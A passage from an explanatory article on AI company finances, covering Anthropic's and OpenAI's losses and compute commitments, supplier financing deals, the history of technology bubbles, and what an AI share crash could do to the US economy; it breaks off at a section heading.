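Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares that are also worth $1 billion. If the shares triple in value, the investor can exchange the loan for $3 billion of shares. The company's accounts then show a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash and the loss arose because investors valued it more highly. The other shareholders do bear a cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company, but a valuation that counts the new shares already includes that cost.

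These charges depend heavily on judgement. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) found that Amazon and Anthropic recorded the same notes at values $15.7 billion apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that investors had already effectively converted the notes, so losses on this scale should not recur.

The operating result is more useful because it leaves out these revaluations. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half, after losing about $1.7 billion in the first quarter and making $974 million in the second. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. Rijo reports that the amended S-1 attributes this loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching staff donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made about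 $1.4 billion.

Cash flow was even better, with Anthropic's operations bringing in $3.93 billion in the first half of 2026, Tully reports. It spent only $482 million on long-lived assets, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. So Anthropic roughly covers its present costs, and the risk is the much larger payments its contracts require later.

### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI has not published an S-1, so less is known about its finances. The best figures come from its audited 2025 accounts, which the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI took in $13.07 billion that year and spent $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion. The difference of nearly $40 billion arose outside operations, where charges like the one on Anthropic's notes appear.

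The operating loss is the more worrying figure, because OpenAI lost $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. But some of its costs used no cash. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had used about $8 billion of cash in 2025, well under half its operating loss.

OpenAI improved a little in the first quarter of 2026. The Information reported revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of around –122%, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. Those figures imply an operating loss of about $7 billion. Anthropic lost about 35 cents per dollar of revenue in the same quarter and 3 cents in the third quarter. The two companies may define their costs differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

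OpenAI's promises are also harder to measure. Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years in November 2025. Three months later, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. OpenAI could revise its plan that way only if much of it was never binding, so the $1.4 trillion figure is a poor guide to what the company owes. Almost half of its costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft, which also owns a large stake in it.

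### Fixed costs and customers who can leave

Anthropic has committed to paying for compute years ahead, but its customers have committed to far less. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers were under contract to pay Anthropic $10.8 billion in the future, about 15% of what it has to pay suppliers in the year starting in October.

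In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, which left $6.0 billion for everything else. If revenue fell by 30% and compute costs stayed the same, the amount left would fall by 58%, to $2.5 billion. Anthropic's other costs were about $5 billion that quarter, so an operating profit of $1 billion would become a loss of $2.5 billion.

The same fall would have hurt more in the third quarter, because compute had become a larger share of revenue.

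| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Difference | $6.0 billion | $7.1 billion |
| Difference if revenue were 30% lower | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Fall in revenue that would remove the difference | 52% | 42% |

The calculation makes the third quarter look somewhat worse than it was, because about half of that quarter's compute came under short-term contracts, which Anthropic could presumably have let expire if customers had left. This protection is temporary, since more of the bill becomes fixed as the long contracts start, including Microsoft's in November 2026.

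Anthropic could also cut research if money ran short. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on developing new models. Anthropic could move chips from research to paying customers instead of renting more, or try to sublet them. But cutting research could lose it customers later, and rents would probably be falling when it sublet the chips.

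Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a company that reserves too little compute loses customers to rivals, while one that reserves too much may be unable to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he explained that Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are accurate, Anthropic has about a one in ten chance of doing worse than planned. But forecasts made in a boom are often too confident, and Anthropic has signed its largest contracts since he spoke.

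The company is also offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum payment. These contracts move part of the risk to customers.

### How much revenue would be enough?

Spending by the four largest cloud companies is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much the whole AI build-out has to earn. These steps give the annual revenue needed for a 9% return.

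1. Their capital spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $1.15 trillion. Assume that three-quarters of it, or $860 billion, is for AI.
2. Tully puts equipment at about 80% of the cost of a data centre. Assume that equipment earns money for five years and buildings for 20.
3. To recover its money with a 9% return, an owner needs $257 a year for every $1,000 of equipment and $110 a year for every $1,000 of buildings. That makes about $196 billion a year.
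4. Running costs add about $48 billion, if they come to 7% of the price of the equipment each year, as for the $40,000 GPU in the earlier example. The owners then need about $245 billion a year.
5. AI companies have other costs to cover as well. If they all spent 48 to 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in its last two reported quarters, customers would have to pay them between $420 billion and $510 billion a year.

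If the four companies spend another $740 billion in 2027, the range rises to between $690 billion and $840 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at $68 billion a year, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's had passed $25 billion a year by February. Together they make about a fifth of the revenue that the spending of 2025 and 2026 requires, although OpenAI has probably grown since. Some of the shortfall is misleading, because Meta and Alphabet use many of their chips to improve advertising and search, and the return on those chips appears in advertising revenue instead of AI sales. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and the smaller companies that rent out GPUs, and it assumes that customers will use everything the four companies build.

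JPMorgan analysts reached a similar figure in November 2025. They calculated that AI investment through 2030 would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return.

The cloud companies depend less on Anthropic than the size of its contracts may suggest. By Sean's arithmetic, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year over the contracts. The three companies plan to spend up to $595 billion in 2026. Most of the return on that spending will have to come from their other customers and their own products.

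### Suppliers that fund their customers

Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March, and Amazon bought about $5 billion under one signed in April. Both have offered to invest more. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent on them.

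| Supplier | Funding for Anthropic under the 2026 deals | What Anthropic has promised to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion, and up to $20 billion more | at least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $15 billion more | at least $110.0 billion |
| Broadcom | up to $42 billion | about $161 billion |

The Broadcom loan is expensive. Its 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

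Suppliers can also help without lending anything themselves. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic obtained more than a gigawatt of TPUs in this way:

1. Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years.
2. A company created for the deal arranged to borrow $34.5 billion from funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with Blackstone and several banks.
3. That company buys the chips in stages and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the debt.
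4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

Google gave a similar guarantee for part of the $15.2 billion borrowed to build five data centres that Anthropic will use. The guarantee covers the rent owed by Fluidstack, the intermediary between Anthropic and the buildings' owners.

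Critics argue that such deals inflate demand. Suppose a chip supplier invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the supplier's chips. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit, although nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. Investors who value the supplier at 25 times its profit might then add $150 billion to its market value. If the AI company later fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its best customer.

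Outsiders also have trouble seeing how far the companies depend on one another. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships. The two companies named each other in only four. Nvidia's 2026 filings, for example, do not name Anthropic.

*Commodification of Intelligence* (Gryc, 2026) defends many of these deals as ordinary finance for expensive infrastructure. A company that wants to drill oil wells and build a pipeline may be too small to get a bank loan on its own. The bank lends once an oil trader promises to buy the company's oil at a set price, and perhaps takes shares in it. Japanese trading firms have financed mines and other projects this way since the 1960s. The arrangement is sound because the trader can sell the oil to many other buyers. Gryc argues that GPUs are similar, since one data centre full of Nvidia chips is much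 like another and the owner can find another tenant.

That holds as long as compute is scarce, but the comparison with oil is weaker in a slump. A few AI companies rent a large share of the world's newest chips. If Anthropic could not pay, chips would probably be in surplus and the other renters would be cutting back too. Broadcom would have to honour its guarantee just as the chips lost most of their value.

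The funding in the table totals $92 billion, less than a quarter of the $392 billion that Anthropic has promised those three suppliers. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers and other investors, which is somewhat reassuring because it means the suppliers have not created most of its demand. But their money may be least available when Anthropic most needs it, because Google can delay part of its funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets.

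Independent lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the chip debt that Broadcom guaranteed, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it did not. If they expected to lose half their money in a default, the extra 2.75 percentage points would compensate them for a 5.5% chance of default each year, or about one in four over five years. The true figure is probably lower, because the extra interest also rewards these lenders for taking the risk and for being last in line for repayment. They evidently thought that Anthropic was likely to pay, though far from certain to. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to stop the build-out soon. But in earlier booms, lenders also financed projects that never paid for themselves.

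### Griffin's condition

Griffin told Burger that everything depends on whether Anthropic can make its models essential in every industry, which fits these accounts well. Customers who are free to leave at any time may still stay for years if they cannot work without the product. Electricity companies build power stations on that basis, although households can switch off their lights whenever they like. If Claude became as hard to do without, Anthropic could safely plan to cover its fixed costs with revenue that customers have not promised.

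Some evidence suggests that this is happening. Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier were spending about nine times as much by September 2026, according to Rijo. But growth like that shows mainly that customers have found new uses for AI, and spending on Ramp had slowed sharply by then. A business that could not manage without Claude would also have reason to secure its supply, as Anthropic has done with compute. The $10.8 billion customers had promised in June would then rise towards the $70.7 billion Anthropic has to pay its suppliers in a year.

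## Do new technologies usually bring bubbles, and who gains in the end?

Griffin's hopes for companies like Anthropic rest partly on the history of the railways and the internet. In both cases, he reportedly said, a bubble came with radical change and the surviving companies led the market for decades. Booms and busts have followed most major innovations when investors could buy shares in the companies that made them. Some survivors did lead for decades, but many of the companies that were largest at the peak did not, and customers have received most of the gains.

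### How often a boom and bust follows an invention

The broadest count comes from *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and two colleagues. They ran statistical tests on the share prices of companies that brought 51 major innovations to market between 1825 and 2000, and found bubbles in 73% of the cases. The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it, and when it made other products more valuable. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) illustrates the last factor with the smartphone, which created a market for apps. All three factors apply strongly to AI.

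To get the 73% figure, Sorescu and her colleagues counted any rapid rise and later fall in share prices as a bubble, even if buyers had paid a sensible price given what they knew. Because their method relies on share prices, it can't cover an innovation that no listed company sold.

Goldfarb and Kirsch, in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), set out to include the technologies that investors ignored. They studied 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, then checked their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Lasers and polyester became large businesses without a boom and bust, and so did FM radio and the refrigerant Freon. Goldfarb and Kirsch found that bubbles were more likely under four conditions:

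- Nobody knows yet how companies will make money from the technology, or which ones will.
- Investors can buy shares in companies that depend almost entirely on it.
- It lends itself to an exciting story about the future.
- Many inexperienced people are investing.

Electric lighting brought a bubble to London but not to Cleveland, Ohio, although both cities had the same technology, which shows how much bubbles depend on the financial market. In April 1879 Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with 12 arc lamps. Rich local businessmen financed his company, and the city had no stock exchange until 1900. About 40 dubious lighting ventures tried to raise money there, apparently with little success. In London, companies using the Brush system sold shares to the public, and traders had up to two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies attracted £7 million in the first five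 months of 1882. In mid-May the main Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days.

Goldfarb and Kirsch rate technologies from 0 to 8 against their conditions for a bubble, and in 2025 Goldfarb gave AI an 8. The score involves a good deal of judgement, and they stress that a bubble may not form even when every condition is present. They also have trouble classifying some past cases, and leave open whether early telephone shares were in a bubble. In 1879, shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company rose from $50 to $600 within months, after its strongest rival agreed to leave the telephone business. Shares in a successor company doubled to $296 by March 1883, halved by the summer of 1884, then recovered to between $200 and $230.

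Booms in whole national stock markets have usually ended less badly than booms in single industries. *Bubble Investing*, a study of world share markets since the start of the twentieth century, found only about a 10% chance that a market that had doubled would lose those gains. Greenwood and colleagues found a crash rate of about half for single industries. An invention can therefore ruin investors in one industry while shares in general hold up, which again supports the narrower version of Griffin's claim.

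Bubbles also occur without new technology. Financial History (2021) traces Britain's bicycle mania of the 1890s to inventions such as the pneumatic tyre, but attributes other bubbles to government policies that raised asset prices. No important invention set off the American housing bubble of the 2000s.

### Why investors overpay for new technologies

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known account in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the past 250 years into five technological revolutions: mechanised cotton mills, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and computing. Each starts with decades of "installation", when financiers pour money into rival ventures and new infrastructure, and asset prices stop reflecting profits. A crash follows. If governments and companies then adapt, the technology spreads through the economy in a long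 period of "deployment", when established companies earn steady profits from it.

Perez's five cases are too few to establish a law, and historians can choose the dates to suit the pattern. AI also fits the pattern awkwardly, because if it belongs to the computing revolution, which Perez dates from 1971, the frenzy should have ended with the dot-com crash.

The journalist Derek Thompson raised a different objection in March 2026. In Perez's pattern, investors build too fast and revenue arrives too slowly, but AI companies' revenue was growing at a historic rate alongside their spending. His objection has since weakened, because businesses' spending on AI barely grew between July and October. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) wrote in November that historical patterns would probably apply to AI, though he was less sure about this bubble than he had been about the housing bubble 20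 years earlier.

William Janeway, a venture capitalist and economist, thinks that some bubbles are useful. Nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology, so careful investors tend to put too little into it. Speculators don't need to know what a railway or a network will earn if they expect to sell their shares at a profit, so they pay for experiments and infrastructure that would otherwise come later or never. Janeway judges a bubble mainly by what it leaves behind and by whether it spreads to the banks. William Quinn and John Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle* that bubbles can encourage innovation, help later inventors, and finance projects that would go unfunded in a perfectly efficient market.

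A bubble can still be a poor investment. *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) uses more than a million patents to compare share prices with later results. During bubbles, an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than the results justified. The innovation also hurt competitors' profits, but their share prices hardly moved.

They attribute this to disagreement about which companies will win. Suppose ten companies compete for a market that will be worth $100 billion to a single winner. Each has a one in ten chance, so each is worth $10 billion. But the people who buy a company's shares are those who rate its chances highest. If each company's buyers think it has a 14% chance, it will trade at $14 billion, and the ten together will cost $140 billion. That is 40% too much, even though every investor is right about what the market will be worth.

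### A boom and bust without foolish investors

Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi of the University of Chicago showed that share prices can rise and collapse even if every investor is rational. Their argument starts with uncertainty about growth, which makes prices both high and volatile. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) gives the example of a share that pays $1 a year, with investors requiring a 10% return. If the dividend is certain to grow by 5% a year, the share is worth $20. If growth is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, but the share is worth $55.56, because the good outcome adds far more than the bad one takes away. If the chance of 9% growth then falls from 50% to 40%, the share loses 16% of its value.

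The full model, which Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, set out mathematically, works as follows:

1. Someone invents a technology. Nobody knows whether it would make the economy as a whole more productive or less.
2. A few small companies try it while everyone else keeps the old methods. If it fails, most people lose almost nothing, so investors don't demand an extra return for the risk. The uncertainty raises the price of these companies' shares, as in the example.
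3. Investors learn from the companies' results. Good results raise expected profits, and share prices climb.
4. After eight years, the rest of the economy switches to the technology if its expected benefit is large enough to cover the cost of converting and the risk. At the outset the chance of this is only about 2%.
5. As the switch becomes likely, everyone's wealth starts to depend on a technology that nobody fully understands. Investors now require a higher return on shares, especially those of the new companies. This pushes prices down, and eventually it outweighs the good news about profits.

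As a rough example, good news about growth doubles the price of the earlier $25 share to $50. If the return investors require then rises from 9% to 12%, the price drops to $20, although nobody has learned anything bad about the company.

Pástor and Veronesi simulated the economy 50,000 times. When the technology succeeded, the new companies' shares typically soared, then took an average of five years to fall from peak to bottom. Across all the simulations, however, investors earned the return they had expected. They couldn't have profited by selling early, because they didn't know which technologies would succeed. Crashes seem predictable to a historian who looks only at successes such as railways and the internet. Griffin's examples of radical transformations have the same bias, because they exclude technologies that failed.

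The model fits the internet boom fairly well. In 1997 the Nasdaq index moved about 1% for each 1% move in other American shares. By 2002 it moved about 2%, as one would expect if the risk was spreading to the whole economy. The ratio of Nasdaq companies' market value to the accounting value of their assets fell by 5.3 points in 2.7 years. The model gives a fall of 4.5 points in the same time if adoption is assumed to be faster, taking six years. Similarly, American railway shares fell further than other shares in the 1850s as the lines spread west of the Mississippi.

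Goldfarb and Kirsch object that rational models don't explain why bubbles attract so many novices, and that in a very uncertain market a clever economist can justify almost any price. Recent events don't match the model closely either. It predicts that other shares will fall along with the new companies' shares, but most other shares held up well when chip shares slid in October and November 2026.

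If the model is right, though, AI shares could fall because AI succeeds. If Anthropic became essential to every industry, as Griffin says it must, investors would demand a higher return for owning its shares.

### The railway boom of the 1840s

British railways earned good profits in the early 1840s, and interest rates were low. Railway shares roughly doubled between the start of 1843 and August 1845, and promoters proposed more than a thousand new lines. Between 1845 and 1847 Parliament authorised over 8,000 miles of track, about four times what the country had at the end of 1843. Construction peaked in 1847, when railway companies spent about £44 million, roughly 7% of national income. By comparison, the $740 billion that the four largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of American output, and some of that will be spent abroad.

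Many buyers paid only a small deposit on their shares and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Someone with £100 could put down £5 on each of 20 shares with a face value of £50, and would then owe another £900. As construction went ahead, the companies demanded the money, and shareholders had to sell other investments to pay.

By the spring of 1850 railway shares had fallen by about two-thirds from their peak in August 1845. Even with dividends of £4 a year on each £100 invested, someone who bought at the peak had lost around half. New lines competed with old ones, costs exceeded estimates, and the Great Western cut its dividend from 8% in the mid-1840s to 4% by 1850. George Hudson, the most famous railway promoter, fell from power in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had paid dividends out of their own capital.

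Most of the failures were projects that had never carried a passenger. Companies abandoned about a third of the mileage Parliament had approved, while the large operating railways mostly survived. The London and North Western, formed in 1846, and the Midland, formed in 1844, remained among the leading companies until the government reorganised the railways in 1923. Griffin's claim about survivors therefore holds for the railways, but people who bought at the peak still did badly, because they had paid for much higher profits than even the winners made.

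The country gained far more. Britain had about 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, three times as much as before the boom. The economic historian Gary Hawke estimated that by 1865, moving the same goods and people without railways would have cost England and Wales up to about a tenth of their national income.

### The internet boom

The Nasdaq index closed at 1,005 on 9 August 1995, the day the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. It peaked at 5,132 in March 2000 and fell 77% to 1,185 by September 2002. Goldfarb and Kirsch put the loss at $4.4 trillion. An index of 400 dot-com companies rose tenfold in little more than two years, then lost 80% in nine months. Someone who bought the Nasdaq at its peak waited until 2015 to get their money back, or until 2018 after inflation.

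American venture capital funds invested about $100 billion in 2000, and Goldfarb and Kirsch estimate that people founded 50,000 internet companies between 1998 and 2002. The research firm Webmergers counted more than 800 that had closed or gone bankrupt by the middle of 2002. One was eToys, an online toy shop. At $86 a share, it was worth $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, although its revenue for all of 1999 was about equal to one day's revenue at Toys "R" Us. Its shares fell to 9 cents, and it closed in March 2001. Toys "R" Us later went bankrupt too, after losing customers to Walmart and Amazon.

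Amazon's shares, which Griffin regrets selling, closed at a peak of $106.69 in December 1999 and at $5.97 in September 2001, before adjusting for a later share split. That is a fall of 94%, which turns $100 into $6. To get back to $100, the shares had to rise about 17-fold:

$100 ÷ $6 = 16.7

They did so in October 2009, almost ten years after the peak. By the end of 2025 they were worth about 43 times their 1999 high, a gain of almost 16% a year.

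Few investors could have known in 1999 that Amazon was the internet stock to keep. Suppose someone had put $100 into each of ten internet companies that December, and nine went to zero while the tenth was Amazon. By the end of 2025, their $1,000 would have become about $4,300. The same money in the S&P 500 would have grown to more than $4,600, before dividends.

Amazon was also still a small company in March 2000. The six largest American technology companies of the time had mixed fortunes.

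| Company | First passed its boom-time peak | Share price at the end of 2025, compared with that peak |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2016 | 8.1 times |
| Cisco | 2025 | 0.96 times |
| Intel | not by the end of 2025 | 0.5 times |
| Oracle | mid-2010s | 4.2 times |
| IBM | 2010 | 2.1 times |
| Lucent | never | 0.03 times, when Alcatel took it over in 2006 |

These figures adjust for share splits but leave out dividends and businesses that the companies later spun off. An investor who put $100 into each of the six companies at its peak would have had about $1,600 by the end of 2025, half of it from Microsoft. The same $600 put into the S&P 500 at its March 2000 peak would have grown to about $2,700.

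Cisco is the most useful comparison for Nvidia. It remained the leading maker of network equipment, and its sales and profits grew to several times their 2000 levels. But its shares took 25 years to recover because they had been so expensive relative to its profits. Nvidia was much cheaper by that measure at the end of 2025, so its shareholders need far less growth, provided its present profits last.

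Most of the companies that came to dominate the internet were minor, private or not yet founded when the dot-com bubble peaked. In March 2000, Apple was worth roughly $20 billion, Google had not gone public, and Facebook did not exist. Griffin's claim about decades of leadership is true of these companies, but someone who bought the market leaders of 2000 would have missed nearly all of them.

### Who keeps the gains

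Griffin told Burger that his 13-year-old son was amazed anyone had been alive before the internet. The boy benefits from the internet every day without owning any internet shares. Economists have tried to measure how much of a technology's value goes to users like him and how much its makers keep.

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) explains the calculation. In the first year, innovators capture about 7% of the benefit as profit beyond a normal return. That extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals copy the idea or improve on it, while customers go on benefiting. If the benefit itself stays constant for ever and investors require a 9% return, the innovators' share of its present value comes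 out at Nordhaus's figure:

7% × 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.20) = 2.2%

Nordhaus used this to explain the dot-com boom. Shares in computer, software and telecom companies gained about $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000. Fast productivity growth could have justified that gain if the companies had kept 90% of the benefits. With the share companies usually keep, it justified about $400 billion. Investors may have been right about how useful the internet would become and still have paid many times too much.

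The 2.2% is an average across very different industries. Drug companies can keep much of a medicine's value while their patents last, but weather forecasters keep almost none of the value of a better forecast. AI developers have some protection because a leading model is expensive to build and run. But rivals have tended to catch up within months, and the price of work that only GPT-4 could do in 2023 has fallen by well over 90%, with nearly all of the saving going to customers.

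Anthropic's share price implies that it will keep much more of the value it creates than the average innovator. Buyers at the first day's closing price need it to earn about $167 billion a year by 2036. If it kept 2.2%, the average Nordhaus found, its models would have to provide about $7.6 trillion of benefits that year, almost a quarter of America's present output. If it kept 20%, $835 billion would be enough. The comparison is rough, because Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return and measured them over an innovation's whole life.

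Surviving companies can also gain from the boom itself. Sorescu and colleagues found that innovators typically sold new shares during a bubble and raised more money when the bubble was larger. Amazon borrowed €690 million in February 2000, weeks before the crash, on terms it could hardly have obtained a year later, and the money helped it survive. If Anthropic's shares turn out to have been overpriced, the people who bought them in the November sale will have paid for much of its compute at a loss.

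Investors' returns depend mostly on when they buy. Sorescu and colleagues found that innovators' shares beat the market over a whole bubble, including the fall. In Pástor and Veronesi's simulation of the internet boom, the new companies' market value rises fivefold and then halves, so someone who bought at the start still has two and a half times their money, but someone who bought at the top has lost half. An investor who takes Griffin's history as a reason to own AI shares therefore needs to know how far the boom has already gone, which they can't learn from that history.

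## What would a crash in AI shares do to the economy?

A crash in AI shares would probably slow the US economy sharply or cause a mild recession, because households would spend less and companies would stop building data centres. The damage would be worse if the crash also crippled lenders. AI debt is still small next to the mortgage losses of 2008, but it is growing fast and outsiders struggle to trace who owes what to whom.

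### Households spend less

People who own shares feel poorer when prices fall, and some of them put off buying a car or retiring. Forecasters commonly assume that each dollar of lost share wealth cuts spending by 2 to 3 cents a year. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimated 3.2 cents by comparing American counties whose residents owned a lot of shares with counties whose residents owned few. When the stock market rose, restaurants and other local businesses added more jobs in the counties where residents owned more shares.

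The 16% fall in the S&P 500 from the earlier example, in which only the ten largest companies lose value, would wipe out about $10 trillion. The cut in yearly spending would be:

$10 trillion × 0.02 = $200 billion

$10 trillion × 0.03 = $300 billion

That is around 1% of American consumer spending. Foreigners own nearly a fifth of American shares, so the cut within the United States would be closer to $160–250 billion.

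Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion and take 3.5 percentage points off the growth of their spending.

Rich households own most shares, but they would not be the only ones hurt by a crash. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026) reports the IMF's warning that lower share or house prices could hit low-income households disproportionately. Many people in those households work in the shops and restaurants where richer people would cut back.

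### Companies stop building

Official accounts of US growth have no separate line for AI investment, and estimates of its share of growth differ mainly in how they treat imports. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis calculated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025, counting imported equipment. Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution for the year close to zero after subtracting imports, because a server built in Taiwan adds to Taiwan's output rather than America's.

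A rough estimate for 2026 falls between the two. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend up to $330 billion more than in 2025, about 1% of US output. If equipment makes up 80% of that and three-quarters of the equipment is imported, then 40% of the extra money, or $132 billion, pays for American work and goods, which is 0.4% of output. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% this year (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*), so AI investment would account for about a sixth of growth, or almost half if imports were not subtracted. The imported share of equipment is a guess, and if it were 90%, the contribution would fall to less than 0.3% of output.

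Growth depends on the change in spending, so AI's direct contribution to growth would disappear if the cloud companies spent the same amount in 2027 as the year before. If they halved their spending, US output would fall by about $150 billion. Adding the fall in household spending would bring the loss to between 1% and 1.25% of output, not counting cuts in spending by people who lost their jobs.

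Asian suppliers would lose more relative to the size of their economies. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that South Korea's exports in September were over 80% higher than a year earlier. Lawder's *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that the IMF has raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because they supply AI hardware.

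### Lenders lose money

The safest AI debt is bonds from the large cloud companies, which insurers, pension funds and ordinary bond funds buy. The Bank of England expects these companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft could keep paying interest through a long slump, so the main risk to bondholders is that the market price of the bonds falls.

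Loans for individual data centres and batches of chips are riskier, because repayment depends on one or two tenants. Private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly to companies, provide much of this finance. For example, in October 2025 Meta moved a data centre in Louisiana into a separate company it owns jointly with funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl. That company sold about $27 billion of bonds, of which the bond manager Pimco bought roughly $18 billion. Meta will rent the site, but the debt does not appear on its balance sheet. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the European Central Bank (ECB) counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments outside the big technology companies' balance sheets.

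Banks lend to some of these projects and to the funds that finance them. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) concludes that a fall in AI assets would not seriously harm euro area banks directly, but could hurt them through their links with other lenders. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes how trouble could spread from private credit to companies unrelated to AI. Direct-lending funds have promised many borrowers money on demand. In a crisis, those borrowers would all ask for it at once, while the funds were themselves short of cash, so the funds would refuse to make new loans.

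Vamvakidis and Wu, both IMF officials, also examined 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies and their suppliers financed one another. The deals involved about $300 billion of shares and $650 billion of debt, in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If a company that made one of these promises got into trouble, the debt would lose value too.

Investors who borrow to buy shares can make a fall steeper. Someone who buys $100 of shares with $50 of borrowed money has $20 of their own left after a 30% fall. The broker may then make a margin call, demanding more cash, and the investor often has to sell shares to raise it. That happened on a small scale after technology shares fell on 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Says Central Banks Must Weigh an AI Growth Slowdown* (2026).

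### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2001

American shares fell by similar amounts in the two crashes, but the recessions were very different.

| | After the dot-com boom | After the housing boom |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
| Fall in US output | about 0.3% | about 4% |
| Highest unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10% |
| Who took the main losses | shareholders and telecom bondholders | homeowners with mortgages, and banks |

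Debt explains most of the difference. A pension fund that loses $3 on shares is $3 poorer, but the loss does little further damage. A bank might fund $100 of loans with $6 of its owners' money and $94 of borrowing. If $3 of the loans go bad, it has $97 of loans and $3 of its owners' money. To bring the owners' money back to 6% of loans, it has to raise new money from investors or shrink its loans to $50. Few investors will put money into a bank in a panic, so a $3 loss can cut lending by $47.

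In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found the same pattern in share and housing booms across 17 countries over 140 years. Bubbles that grew alongside a boom in lending led to deeper recessions and slower recoveries than other bubbles did, and housing bubbles built on credit did the most harm.

The 2001 crash involved debt too. The telecom company WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002 owing about $41 billion, but the losses were spread across many bondholders and no large bank failed. AI borrowing is more like WorldCom's than like the mortgages of 2008, as long as most of the losses would fall on investors who have not borrowed heavily themselves. Regulators are uneasy because they can't be sure of that. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one market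 has become more likely to spread to others.

### What official tests show

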